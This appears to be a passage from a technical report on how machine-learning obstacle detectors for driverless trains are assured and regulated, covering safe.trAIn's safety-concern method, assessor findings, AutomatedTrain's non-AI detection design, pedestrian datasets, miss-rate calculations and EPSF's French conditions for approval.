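Meller and colleagues give the safety target as SIL 2, while Zeller gives it as a limit of 1 per cent on missed obstacles. The two targets agree under IEC 61508, which expects a rarely used SIL 2 function to fail in fewer than 1 per cent of demands. They agree less well under EN 50129, which uses hourly failure rates. The project's analyses found that regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year. A train that runs 5,000 hours a year, meets one such obstacle in that time and has a 1 per cent chance of missing it would average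 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is SIL 1. The same detector would reach SIL 2 only if the train met such obstacles less than once every two years.

### The virtual test field

Only limited testing is possible on a working railway, and it takes great effort, so the partners planned to produce their evidence in simulation. In their virtual test field, the perception software receives real or synthetic sensor data and responds as it would on a train.

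The software under test used cameras, laser scanners and satellite positioning. One neural network marked the track in the camera image, others detected people and large objects, and a separate object detector worked without AI. A fusion program combined the results with a map to determine whether an object was an obstacle. For each test run, an automated pipeline set up the computers, installed the current software, played a scenario, ran the tests and a tool for explaining the results, and then removed everything. This let the partners repeat their tests after every change to a model. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes a separate platform, SafAIre, for standardised evaluation of the models.

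Test data arrived late, which delayed the final safety case and contributed to a three-month extension of the project. The test plan also excluded tests with the complete train control system.

### From a concern to a requirement

Since nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights of a neural network, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, start from the known ways in which learned components go wrong and try to show that each of them is under control. They call these problems AI safety concerns. Examples are wrong labels in the training data and poor performance in bad weather. The method has four steps:

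1. A team of safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts selects the concerns that matter for the system. If the developers use no synthetic pictures, for instance, the concern about synthetic data drops out.
2. The team breaks each concern down into sub-goals that somebody can measure. Nobody can measure robustness in general, but a tester can measure performance in heavy rain.
3. Each sub-goal gets a verifiable requirement, which a test or review can answer with yes or no. Most combine a metric with a threshold. Where there is nothing to count, as with the choice of a model's design, the requirement may be that a given number of independent experts have approved the reasons.
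4. The developers measure, correct what falls short and measure again until they meet every requirement.

The result is a long table with a row for each requirement and the evidence for it. Schnitzer and colleagues derived ten requirements from just three concerns about the track detector. The project lists 22 concerns in total, so at the same ratio the track detector would need about 70 requirements, and a system with three learned detectors would need more than 200.

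The safety case has five "pillars". The landscape belongs to the first, which covers processes. The others are redundancy in the architecture, understanding why the system gives its answers, testing, and monitoring in service. Zeller expects the pillars to compensate for each other's weaknesses but gives no rule for how much weakness in one pillar the others can offset.

### Where the evidence comes from

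The partners attached each requirement to a stage of a development process they call safe MLOps. MLOps is the practice of training, releasing and monitoring machine learning models in a continuous cycle. Zeller and colleagues joined this cycle to the system life cycle in EN 50126, leaving out only manufacture and decommissioning, which machine learning does not change. Evidence arises in roughly this order:

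1. Engineers describe the ODD, analyse the hazards and derive safety goals.
2. They design the architecture and look for both faults and limits of performance that could cause the hazards. A camera that low sun dazzles has a limit of performance, because nothing in it is broken.
3. The data team checks the labels and whether the pictures cover the ODD.
4. Developers train the model and test it alone.
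5. They integrate it with the conventional software and test both in the virtual test field, then on the target computer with real sensors.
6. The system runs on real track, first in shadow mode, where it does not control the train, and later with control.
7. An independent assessor examines the safety case. Once the train is in service, monitors collect unfamiliar situations for the next version.

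The team keeps the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to its sub-claims and evidence. When somebody retrains the model, the diagram shows which evidence needs replacing. Retraining would leave the labelling rules valid but invalidate practically every test result for the model. Zeller and colleagues list as open questions how to give the assessor complete documents after each iteration and how to reuse an earlier assessment.

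### Lack of robustness, from concern to evidence

A network lacks robustness if its performance drops when conditions change, for example when there is dust on the lens. Schnitzer and colleagues apply all four steps to this concern for the track detector, which labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track.

| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks are not relevant to this train | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve the argument for leaving them out | Written argument |
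| The detector copes with the adverse conditions in the ODD | Performance reaches a set threshold in every condition | Measurements on altered pictures, one set per condition |
| A search for further conditions finds no unknown weakness | Performance on the pictures from the search reaches a set threshold | Results of the search, called a counterfactual analysis |

For the first sub-goal, the project judged in its risk analysis that someone was very unlikely to make images to mislead the train, and Schnitzer and colleagues add that researchers dispute the value of defences. CENELEC counts such attacks among its four hard challenges, so an assessor would probably want a stronger argument. The supplier could point out that anyone who wants to cause a collision can do so without knowing about neural networks.

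The second sub-goal covers sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or drops on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes. Real pictures of all these are scarce, so testers alter existing ones, for example by reducing brightness and contrast. They then measure the detector's intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both the detector and the human annotators marked as track, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If the annotators marked 10,000 pixels and the detector 9,500, of which 9,000 coincide, the score is 9,000 / 10,500, or 0.86. The requirement is:

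PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

Here Dᵢ is the set of pictures for condition i, PI is the average IoU, and vᵢ is a threshold that reflects how likely and serious the condition is. Schnitzer and colleagues publish no values for vᵢ.

A high average IoU can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose the camera's picture shows level track from 10 metres ahead. Because distant track looks smaller, everything beyond 100 metres accounts for only about 1 per cent of the track's pixels. In thin fog, a detector could miss all the track beyond that point and still score 0.99, even though a train travelling at 120 km/h needs much more than 100 metres to stop. Giving distant pixels more weight in the score would reveal the problem, but whoever chooses the metric would have to think of doing so.

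The requirement for the third sub-goal is less strict than the sub-goal itself, because it allows some weaknesses as long as the score stays above the threshold. A search may also find no weaknesses because it did not cover the areas where they exist.

The altered pictures are all synthetic data, so they are good evidence only if an artificially darkened photograph affects the network as real dusk would. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier has to justify this assumption.

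### Which concerns the project could address

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report how far the project got with all 22 concerns.

| Outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Metrics and mitigation methods exist | Discriminative bias in the data, inaccurate labels, insufficient representation, inappropriate splitting of the data, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
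| Process evidence, such as reviews, documents and established software practice, can cover them | Inadequate ODD, poorly planned performance requirements, insufficient documentation, insufficient transparency, untrustworthy data sources, missing understanding of the data, poor model design, integration issues |
| Tests of the integrated system can cover them | Hardware issues, operational data issues |
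| The project could not show that they were under control | Gap between synthetic and real data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Not relevant to the train | Concept drift |

The first three rows list concerns for which suitable evidence exists, but they do not show that the project's detector passed the tests. Testing the two concerns in the third row requires the target hardware and a test track or shadow running, which the virtual test field cannot replace. The metrics in the first row sometimes need human judgement. For example, one produces three-dimensional histograms of a data set, which experts must interpret.

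Robustness is in the first row, but the evidence that Schnitzer and colleagues describe for it depends on closing the gap between synthetic and real data, which is in the fourth row. To check for that gap, they propose testing whether the detector scores about equally well on real and synthetic pictures and whether its neurons respond similarly to both. But developers use synthetic pictures mainly for rarely photographed scenes, such as accidents, so there are few real pictures for comparison. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that adequately shows that there is no gap.

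For corner cases, a supplier would need a way to find unusual situations within the ODD, enough tests on them, and a monitor that reliably recognises unfamiliar input in service. The project tried a monitor called PROWL, which stores typical features of each kind of object in the ODD and flags everything else. It correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD for that trial. It also flags parts of known objects when their typical features are hidden. A train should stop for a person in an unusual posture however the monitor classifies them, but stopping for every signal box would make the service impractical.

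Uncertainty covers image noise, gaps in what the model has learned, and input from outside the intended domain. Zeller mentions that the fusion program partly handles uncertainty, but Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project did not address it. The literature describes methods for monitoring data drift, a gradual change in the camera images, but the partners did not apply them to the train.

Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss concept drift, a change in what counts as the right answer, because "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". That is reasonable for the human body, but clothing and scooters do change. These changes are data drift, so the project had no evidence for them either.

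The four missing concerns all affect whether performance in development will hold up in service. This makes them more serious than most of the eight that paperwork can cover, such as an insufficient manual, which a supplier could correct in a week.

### TÜV Rheinland's assessment

Röhrig (2025) gives the assessor's view in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*. TÜV Rheinland assessed an example of the safety case, covering the system and the methods and tools behind it, but only the parts that could be checked within the project. The assessment started late because test data was missing.

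The assessment was not independent in the sense of EN 50129, because TÜV Rheinland had led the work on requirements for the safety case and contributed to the architecture and safety concept before judging the outcome. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes a similar double role, in which the company derived test criteria from standards and then assessed the example. This was sensible for a research project, since nobody knew beforehand what to ask for. Röhrig's criticism carries more weight because his own company had a large share in the project.

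His main finding is that the obstacle detector did not yet perform well enough for its intended use. It was also unclear whether combining the individual detectors improved the result. Zeller presents independent, dissimilar processing paths as a principle of the architecture. The project considered them but, according to Röhrig, did not implement them.

Several parts of the argument did not convince him:

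- the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds
- heat maps of the pixels that influenced a network's answer, because their interpretation is highly subjective
- the tests, which may have been too few and not representative enough

The second point concerns explainability. Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing methods sufficient, but Zeller's own examples support Röhrig. In one test of what a network had learned, the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails" received identical scores, and Zeller concluded that the network was responding to a context common to both. That could be a "Clever Hans" error, but the method has no agreed threshold for deciding whether it is.

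Röhrig also notes that the project did not examine its machine learning tools. Many of them would fall into class T3 of EN 50716, and the user cannot fully check their output.

Röhrig finds EN 50126 and EN 50129 applicable without change to the train's functions as a whole, but expects difficulty in proving that a learned component works correctly. Under EN 50129, engineers should prevent systematic faults or find them by analysis, but in a neural network they can find such faults only by testing. The developers may then be unable to remove a fault without creating others. The project therefore added a "section 2½" to the technical part of the safety case for dangerous malfunctions that have been found in testing but not corrected. Braband and Schäbe's proposal had no such place for known faults. The supplier must still show that the remaining faults are rare enough in service, and Röhrig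 considers it unresolved how to derive an error rate in service from test results.

He considers the basic method promising and thinks it mainly needs to be carried out more fully and precisely. But he sees no set of measures that would satisfy a given SIL for every application, so each supplier would have to argue its own case. Assessors would spend less time checking conformity with rules and more on expert judgement, and the result would depend heavily on the assessor.

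### DIN DKE SPEC 99002 and 99004

*VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026) credits VDE, Germany's electrical engineering association, with initiating the project's two specifications. Experts from outside the project helped write them, and both are available to the whole sector.

DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications. TÜV Rheinland chaired the working group, which finished at the end of 2024, and the specification appeared early in 2025. It is meant for manufacturers, operators, assessors, authorities and researchers, who use different vocabularies. Railway engineers, for instance, use "validation" to mean checking a system against users' needs, while machine learning developers often use it to mean testing a model on held-out data during training.

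DIN DKE SPEC 99004 covers how to specify an ODD for railways. VDE describes it as a reliable basis for companies and test centres to set the operating limits of AI applications. It took longer than planned because the partners wanted more rounds of comments, which was another reason for the project's extension. In safe.trAIn the ODD was also described in Python, so software could use it directly. The document matters for the safety case because the conditions in a robustness test come from the ODD, so if a supplier omits wet leaves on the lens, no one will set a threshold for them.

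Neither document changes EN 50716, and a common format for the ODD does not determine how well a detector must perform within it.

### Does the absence of concerns give a failure rate?

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that addressing the concerns does not yield an estimate of the probability of harm. A network could have perfect labels, well-separated data and complete documentation and still miss one person in ten. The safe.trAIn target therefore depends on a separate measurement. Zeller defines the failure probability as 1 − recall, where

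recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of obstacles the system detects and FN is the number it misses, counted over a set of scenarios with known correct answers.

This measurement is feasible for a 1 per cent limit. By the 3 / n rule, about 300 independent encounters without a miss are enough for 95 per cent confidence, or about 470 if the detector misses one. Testing two kinds of obstacle separately in each of the six groups of robustness conditions would need only 3,600 encounters, or 600 hours at one staged encounter every ten minutes. Schnitzer and colleagues motivate their method partly by arguing that a statistical estimate would need an impractically large number of test samples, which is true for SIL 4 but not for this target.

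Testing 300 encounters does not establish that they resemble those in service. The list of concerns helps here, because each concern is a possible reason why the measured recall might be wrong. If pictures from the same recording end up in both the training and the test data, the score is too high. If annotators overlooked people in the bushes, the detector's misses there are not counted. Eliminating these errors makes the 1 per cent figure more credible, but the concerns that the project left open can still invalidate it. Suppose the detector misses 0.5 per cent of obstacles in the tested scenarios and half of those in untested corner cases. If corner cases make up 2 per cent of encounters, the overall miss rate is 1.5 per cent, and the detector fails its target.

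None of the 22 concerns covers how often trains meet obstacles, which the supplier also needs for an hourly rate.

### Who sets the thresholds, and what the list leaves out

A team of safety, AI and railway experts sets the thresholds by judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer accept this because it is not always possible to determine how much a single concern affects the safety of the whole train. Schnitzer and colleagues require the team to set each threshold in advance, which prevents developers from lowering it after a bad result, though the team could still choose a lenient one at the start. In safe.trAIn, the team came from suppliers, research institutes and assessors, and included no railway duty holder who would have to answer for the consequences.

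The best remedy would be to derive each threshold from the 1 per cent limit. For the track detector, engineers could work out how many obstacles the system would wrongly place outside the train's path at a given error in the detected track, and set the threshold accordingly. The fog example shows that IoU is poorly suited to this, and an error in metres at a stated distance would be better.

Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim their list is complete. It comes from published research, much of it on cars. They compare it with the established lists engineers use to identify hazards, and they advise projects to extend it. TÜV Rheinland's assessment suggests adding at least faulty development tools, which are not among the 22 concerns. The list also omits common-cause failures between two detectors, although the pillar on redundancy may cover them. The sub-goals can also be incomplete, and Schnitzer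 and colleagues mention that a team may lose information when it breaks a concern down.

Longer lists can also make a safety case unwieldy. Zeller and Schnitzer cite the safety case that Borg and colleagues wrote in 2023 for a car that brakes for pedestrians. Although the car's ODD was very restricted, the argument became huge, and it was still unclear whether it was complete.

Roßbach and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Evaluating AI-based components in autonomous railway systems*. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, they formally describe the railway environment and the ODD, generate test cases, evaluate the AI component, and monitor it in service. Zeller and Schnitzer object that such a safety case may be incomplete, but the same objection applies to their own.

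The two methods are likely to miss different things. An engineer who builds tests from a description of the railway environment has a good chance of including a tree that leans over the line, because the description includes trees and overhead wires, but no AI safety concern would prompt anyone to think of it. These tests would not show that the developers had already trained on the same recordings, which the concern about splitting the data would lead someone to check. A supplier could combine the methods fairly easily, since the safe MLOps process already begins with the ODD. Other industries will probably help extend the list of AI concerns, because their networks have the same weaknesses, but only railways are likely to compile a complete list of what can lie on a track.

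## AutomatedTrain: test runs and image data

The safe.trAIn partners developed their detector mainly in simulation. In the same period, another German project, AutomatedTrain, was preparing to run a real train with nobody in the cab. It did so in 2026, using a design with no machine learning in any function that protects people.

DB InfraGO, Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, coordinated the project from July 2023 to September 2026. Its eight partners included Siemens Mobility and Bosch Engineering, and the economics ministry contributed about €42.6 million. The partners fitted two trains with nearly identical hardware but different software.

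### From the siding to the platform and back

The train that drove itself was a Mireo, a regional train that Siemens Mobility had converted. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from Deutsche Bahn's digital rail programme, describes its runs at Siemens Mobility's own test centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath:

1. The control centre sends the train a mission, which lists the steps it has to carry out.
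2. The train starts up, tests its systems and brakes, and reports whether it is ready.
3. It runs from the siding to the first platform at up to 40 km/h, watching the track ahead with its sensors.
4. On a further command it returns to the siding, parks and shuts itself down.

A driver usually needs about 20 minutes to prepare both cabs, plus the walk to the train. Some checks remain manual, such as those on the device that stops the train if the driver becomes incapacitated.

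The partners presented the project on 8 September 2026 at a freight railway's site in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Siemens Mobility's press release of the same title reports that the train detected obstacles by itself and reacted appropriately. It does not state how many obstacles there were, what kind they were, or how many the train missed.

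The runs had no driver and no passengers, though Siemens Mobility does not say whether engineers were on board. In an earlier German trial, in 1996, Deutsche Bahn automated a freight shuttle for Volkswagen over 13 kilometres of main line. According to Railway Gazette's *Automated train positioning trials*, the transport ministry insisted that a member of staff ride in the cab to watch for obstacles. The Mireo ran without such an observer, but on a closed test site.

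Siemens Mobility's head of rail infrastructure, Marc Ludwig, claims that the project proves fully automated driving feasible "in open rail systems", but the test conditions were much narrower. The scenario in Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) excludes level crossings and stretches where a train has to coast without power. It also relies on ETCS to prevent collisions with other trains, and the design assumes that ETCS is in full operation. Under 2 per cent of the German network met that condition in 2025, according to Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* (2026), a news agency report.

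The assessor TÜV Süd examined the architecture and requirements, which the partners had developed under phases 1 to 5 of the EN 50126 life cycle. Design and implementation come later in that life cycle, so the assessment provides no evidence of how well the finished detector finds people.

The second train, a Class 430 from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, carried Bosch's detector on public track between Esslingen and Kirchheim. A qualified driver operated the train because it is not authorised to run without one, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026). The detector ran in shadow mode and had no access to the train's controls, so the train kept its existing authorisation. Bosch had first tested the equipment on a stationary mock-up in August 2024 and, from October, on a moving one in Spandau, according to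 Bosch Engineering.

### Four zones with fixed reactions

ETCS sets how far the train may go, and ATO drives it there as it would with a driver in the cab. The partners added a detection system that reports where an object is, a processing module that chooses the reaction according to the object's zone, and a recorder for the sensor data.

| Zone | What is there | Reaction | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
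| 1 | Person or object on the train's path, within emergency braking distance plus a margin | Horn, emergency brake, message to the control centre | SIL 1 |
| 2 | Person beside the path, moving towards it | Horn, ordinary brake, message | Basic Integrity |
| 3 | Person or object on the path, farther away | Horn, ordinary brake, message | No safety requirement |
| 4 | Unauthorised person farther from the path or farther ahead | Message only | No safety requirement |

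The engineers chose the size of zones 2 and 3 to give people time to react. Zone 2 is wide enough for somebody who hears the horn to stop before reaching the track, and zone 3 is long enough for somebody on the track to get off before the train comes within emergency braking distance.

If a person is standing on the track 200 metres ahead of the train, the module sounds the horn and gives ATO a stopping point short of the person, which it keeps updating as the train approaches. If the person stays and comes within zone 1, the module applies the emergency brake by sending a command straight to the train's control system. Bypassing ETCS shortens the reaction time and avoids a change to SIL 4 equipment, which would be slow and expensive to approve.

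Only zone 1 has a SIL, because the emergency brake is still available after a failure in any other zone. ATO-RISK also adopted SIL 1 for trains entering a station slowly.

After stopping for an obstacle, the train does not restart by itself. The obstacle might be under the coupling, where the sensors cannot detect it, so a person in the control centre has to decide whether the train can restart.

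### Detecting an object without recognising it

The train makes the same emergency stop for a child, a dog or a pallet in zone 1, so the detector only has to establish that something is there and can do without machine learning. Digitale Schiene Deutschland cites the current standards as its reason for planning no safety-relevant function with AI. A supplier who follows this design has nothing to justify under row 13 of EN 50716 in the function that stops the train.

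The sensor set combines ultrasound, laser scanners, long-range radar, colour cameras and infrared cameras. The laser scanners cover all required areas, while the cameras are mainly for higher speeds and for later functions that must distinguish objects. The partners checked the layout by ray tracing. A program placed an obstacle of the smallest relevant size at each possible position ahead of the train and calculated whether enough laser beams would hit it. An assessor can verify this much more easily than the contents of a neural network.

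To avoid braking for railway equipment, the system compares each detected object with a digital map and discards those that belong to the infrastructure, such as signal posts. This step is also the most obvious source of false negatives. If the train's position is a metre out, or the map still shows a cabinet that workers have removed, the system could discard a person as a known object. The map and the positioning therefore need the same care as the detector.

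The design allows machine learning outside the safety function, for recognising warning vests, which helps the control centre decide whether somebody is authorised to be there. Codewerk, a software company in the project, used AI to draft test cases for the computing platform, which test engineers then adapted, and aimed to cut the testing effort by more than half. EN 50716 treats this use of AI as a matter of development tools. The recorded sensor data are also meant to support future AI functions, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain environment sensor system*.

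An empty train running at 40 km/h can stop for every obstacle with little harm. If a full train on a main line did the same, it would make emergency stops for plastic bags, which is why Rosić and colleagues wanted detectors to classify obstacles. A supplier who extended the AutomatedTrain design to such a line would probably need machine learning to decide when not to brake, and a wrong decision could kill somebody.

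### Why depot runs come first

Under the braking assumptions used for the drivers' eyesight, a train needs about 100 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 760 metres from 120 km/h. The shorter distance makes the sensor's task much easier. To hit the ground less than 30 centimetres apart, neighbouring laser beams must be within 0.17 degrees of each other at 100 metres and within 0.02 degrees at 760 metres.

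Drivers already make these runs on sight, meaning they must always be able to stop short of an obstacle. The partners could adopt that duty as a requirement, whereas main-line drivers are not expected to stop in time for every obstacle.

The risk to the public is low, since there are no passengers on board and few outsiders nearby. Staff are more exposed, because the project expects more people around the tracks in stabling areas than elsewhere, which is one reason trains run on sight there. Most of these people are trained workers who know what the horn means. But fewer accidents can be discounted as unavoidable, because at 40 km/h nearly every missed detection in clear view leads to a collision the train could have prevented.

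### RemODtrAIn

The follow-on project, RemODtrAIn, returns to learned obstacle detection but keeps a human in control. An operator at a desk at the depot will drive an ICE 4 high-speed train over a public 5G network. Siemens Mobility leads the project, and the economics ministry supports it with €17 million. Siemens Mobility's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* lists twelve partners and gives 2028 as the year for vehicle testing and validation.

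The partners will split the tests across several sites. According to the German Aerospace Center's (DLR) *RemODtrAIn project launch*, the ICE 4 tests will take place at the Cologne-Nippes depot, and an older diesel train will be used to test the radio link at Annaberg-Buchholz. Siemens Mobility plans to test obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn in daily operation, where the detector would encounter far more varied scenes than at a depot.

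DLR describes the AI in the detector as "a support system". How much safety credit it needs will depend on how well the operator can do the job without it. In darkness or with a dirty lens, an operator watching the track through a camera and a detector using the same images may both miss a person. Each second of transmission delay also adds 11 metres to the stopping distance at 40 km/h.

### Pictures of people on the track

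Developers who want a learned detector to do more than support an operator need images of people on railway lines, but few are public. Tagiew and colleagues count only seven open annotated datasets from 2019 to 2023 that include people, all relatively small. One is OSDaR23, the first open annotated dataset for main lines that combines several kinds of sensor. Its 1,534 frames were recorded with six colour cameras, three infrared cameras, radar and a laser scanner, so developers can test whether radar still detects a person the cameras have lost.

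RailGoerl24, the Görlitz collection with unblurred faces, was recorded with only one colour camera but contains many more pictures and people. Its amateur actors appear alone and in groups, with and without warning jackets. Some are elderly or pregnant, one is with a child, and one wears a kangaroo costume. The scenes also include people who appear suicidal, although safety assessments usually leave suicides out.

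Such scenes help find faults in a detector. One that misses the person in the kangaroo costume, for example, may be relying on the outline of ordinary clothes. The scenes cannot be used to estimate the miss rate in service, because the actors staged unusual cases far more often than they occur there.

The number of pictures also makes the collection look larger than it is. The team filmed 61 sequences at 25 pictures per second, all at one place on 24 April 2024, and annotated every fifteenth picture. The 12,205 annotated pictures therefore represent about two hours of video. Successive annotated pictures show the same people 0.6 seconds apart, so the 33,556 marked persons are not independent tests. If they were, and a detector found all of them, the 3 / n rule would support a miss rate below 1 in 11,000. If each sequence counted as one test, the rule would support only a miss rate below 1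 in 20.

The images also show distant people at low resolution, because the camera's 1,920 pixels cover a wide view of 85.7 degrees. By the pinhole formula, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 18 pixels high at 100 metres and 2 pixels high at 760 metres. Good scores on these images would be relevant to a depot but would provide almost no evidence about performance on a train travelling at 120 km/h.

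### Measured results from trials

Tagiew and colleagues published RailGoerl24 without detection scores. The most concrete results come from the Dutch stabling trials that Europe's Rail reported in 2026. In those trials, the train consistently kept the prescribed safety distance of 15 metres when approaching buffer stops and trains it was to couple to. People near the platform edge triggered temporary speed restrictions. In static tests at Amersfoort, a person in the protection zone beside the track also led to a lower speed.

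Buffer stops and parked trains are large objects in expected places, so stopping reliably for them is weak evidence that the system would do the same for people. It typically recognised people at 50 to 70 metres. If the train has to stop 15 metres short of a person, 35 to 55 metres remain for reacting and braking, which allows 22 to 28 km/h on the same braking assumptions. The detector would have to recognise people considerably farther away to support runs at AutomatedTrain's 40 km/h.

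These trials give distances and reactions, which a railway needs to set speeds, but calculating a hazard rate requires the share of people the detector fails to report in time.

### From pictures to hours

Developers usually score a detector by picture, counting the marked persons it finds in each one. A train needs to find each person only once, as long as it does so early enough to stop. Suppose a detector misses 4 per cent of persons per picture and takes ten pictures of somebody before the train has to brake. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all ten is:

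0.04¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

If the misses are fully correlated, a detector that misses a person once misses them every time, and the probability remains 4 per cent. The two results differ by a factor of about four trillion, although the score per picture is the same in both cases.

The table adds two intermediate cases. The first reuses the redundant detector example, with a miss rate of 1 per cent in good light and 31 per cent in poor light, and one encounter in ten happens in poor light. In the second, the detector never finds 3 per cent of people, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses the others in 1 per cent of pictures. The hourly rates assume one person in danger every 5,000 hours, the rough figure from the Serbian survey.

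| How the misses are related | Person missed in all ten pictures | Misses per hour | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Better than SIL 4 requires |
| Dependent on the light only | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Better than SIL 4 requires |
| 3 per cent of people never found | 3 × 10⁻² | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Fully correlated | 4 × 10⁻² | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

The last two rows are probably closer to reality. Ten pictures taken at ten per second span one second, in which a train at 40 km/h moves 11 metres. The person's coat and posture, the background and the light hardly change. The result depends on the few people the detector cannot find at all, and improving its score on everyone else makes no difference.

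The probability of failure also depends on the decision rule. To avoid false alarms, a supplier might have the train brake only after the detector has found a person in three of the ten pictures. Even if misses are independent, this raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A tester who wants an hourly rate therefore has to work with encounters:

1. Group the pictures so that each approach to a person counts once.
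2. Discard the pictures taken after the last point at which the train could still have stopped.
3. Apply the rule that the train uses to decide whether to brake.
4. Divide the number of missed people by the number of encounters.
5. Multiply by the number of encounters per hour on the line in question.

The second step can remove most of the good results, because people are easiest to detect when they are close. If a person becomes visible at 240 metres, a train at 40 km/h has 140 metres, or about 126 pictures, to detect them. A train at 120 km/h has none, because it needed to start braking 520 metres before the person became visible.

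The last step can change the answer just as much. Suppose that in a busy depot somebody stands on the track ahead of the train once every 100 running hours. A detector that misses 4 per cent of these people would fail 4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, 40 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. To stay within SIL 1, it could miss at most one person in 1,000, and showing this would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

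RailGoerl24 has no sequence in which the train approaches a person, so it cannot supply these encounters. Shadow running, as on the Class 430, provides real approaches and false alarms, and can show how often people stand on a line. But people are so rarely in danger during shadow running that testers would have to stage most of the approaches. They would probably use dummies, because the train may fail to stop in any test that can measure a miss rate.

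## What French, British and EU regulators ask for

A supplier that had measured a detector's misses over thousands of encounters would still need permission to run the train. None of the projects in the earlier sections took a learned safety function to that stage, so there is no precedent to follow, but the French safety authority, EPSF, has set out what it would want to know. EPSF authorises trains, fixed installations and railway operators in France, and audits the operators afterwards.

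EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (October 2023) sets out the conditions drawn up by an internal working group. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, presented the same conditions to the International Railway Safety Council. EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning and calls its note an initial collection of thoughts, so the conditions are not binding. An applicant who ignored them might still be asked about them when applying.

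EPSF considers two uses of machine learning. In one, a conventional program makes the safety decision using a model's output, as in the freight train design by Haxthausen and colleagues. In the other, the model advises a person. EPSF leaves aside models that make the safety decision themselves because it thinks they need more study.

### One authorisation for the whole train

French authorisation covers a complete vehicle or a complete fixed installation, so a supplier cannot get a neural network, or the device that contains it, authorised on its own. The applicant therefore has to describe the learned component's inputs and outputs, and how the train uses those outputs.

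EPSF illustrates the reason with a camera system that classifies what is ahead as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. For a human, animal, tree or rock, the train makes an emergency stop. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the line could spread to a stopped train. The table shows how the train would react to some possible misclassifications.

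| What is ahead | What the model reports | What the train does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Tree | Emergency braking | None, since the correct answer leads to the same reaction |
| Person | No obstacle | Continues | Possible collision |
| Person | Smoke | Accelerates | Possible collision at a higher speed |
| Smoke | Rock | Emergency braking | Train may stop beside a fire |
| Nothing | Rock | Emergency braking | Delay, and possibly a fall on board |

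The safety case therefore does not need a single accuracy figure for all six classes. EPSF wants to know how well the model distinguishes an obstacle from a clear track and how well it recognises smoke, and an overall figure would not show either. The example also shows that a more elaborate reaction can make it more dangerous to confuse one object with another. In the AutomatedTrain design, no object ahead can make the train speed up, so this kind of error is much less dangerous.

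The description must also state the area of use, which corresponds to the operational design domain (ODD): maximum speed, light, weather and any duties passed to the operator or maintainer. A train's authorisation already includes an area of use, but that area concerns technical compatibility with the network. Boucault and colleagues think the concept may have to be widened for learned systems, and want a guarantee that the train is never used outside its area of use.

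### Accuracy within a stated area of use

EPSF's basic condition is that an accuracy level can be determined and demonstrated for each output in the area of use. An output counts as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time. EPSF sets this condition because its way of accepting risk requires the safety demonstration to give a frequency for each hazard, so the contribution of any learned component to a hazard must be quantified. EN 50129 does not quantify systematic failures, so EPSF is closer to Braband and Schäbe than to the standard on this point.

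To show where the errors come from, EPSF imagines a model that separates signals showing "proceed" from all others. There is a true boundary between the two groups, which nobody knows. The model may fall short of it in three ways:

- The chosen type of model cannot follow the boundary exactly, however well it is trained.
- The training pictures do not represent everything the train will meet.
- Training stops at a solution that small adjustments cannot improve, although a better one exists elsewhere.

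EPSF asks whether an applicant must prove that training reached the best possible result. Such proof seems unnecessary, because a test on fresh, representative pictures measures the combined effect of all three shortfalls, and a network that is not the best of its type may still be good enough. Making the test pictures representative is the hard part, because a test set with the same gaps as the training pictures will not reveal those gaps.

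The note does not specify how many tests an applicant needs. Boucault and colleagues do not expect a formal proof of accuracy given the current state of the art, and they assume that part of the demonstration will be statistical. For that part, the 3/n rule gives the minimum number of tests for a given limit.

EPSF expects the application to include the reasons for the model's architecture, a description of the training, the origin of the validation images, and the metric and the reasons for choosing it. The supplier must also run the validation tests on the hardware configuration that the train will use.

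### Keeping the accuracy after the train enters service

The second condition is a monitoring process, because accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model. Sensors age, a replacement windscreen may have a different tint, and the railway may introduce a new design of signal gantry. EPSF considers that training can become outdated, and asks whether the certification needs a periodic review.

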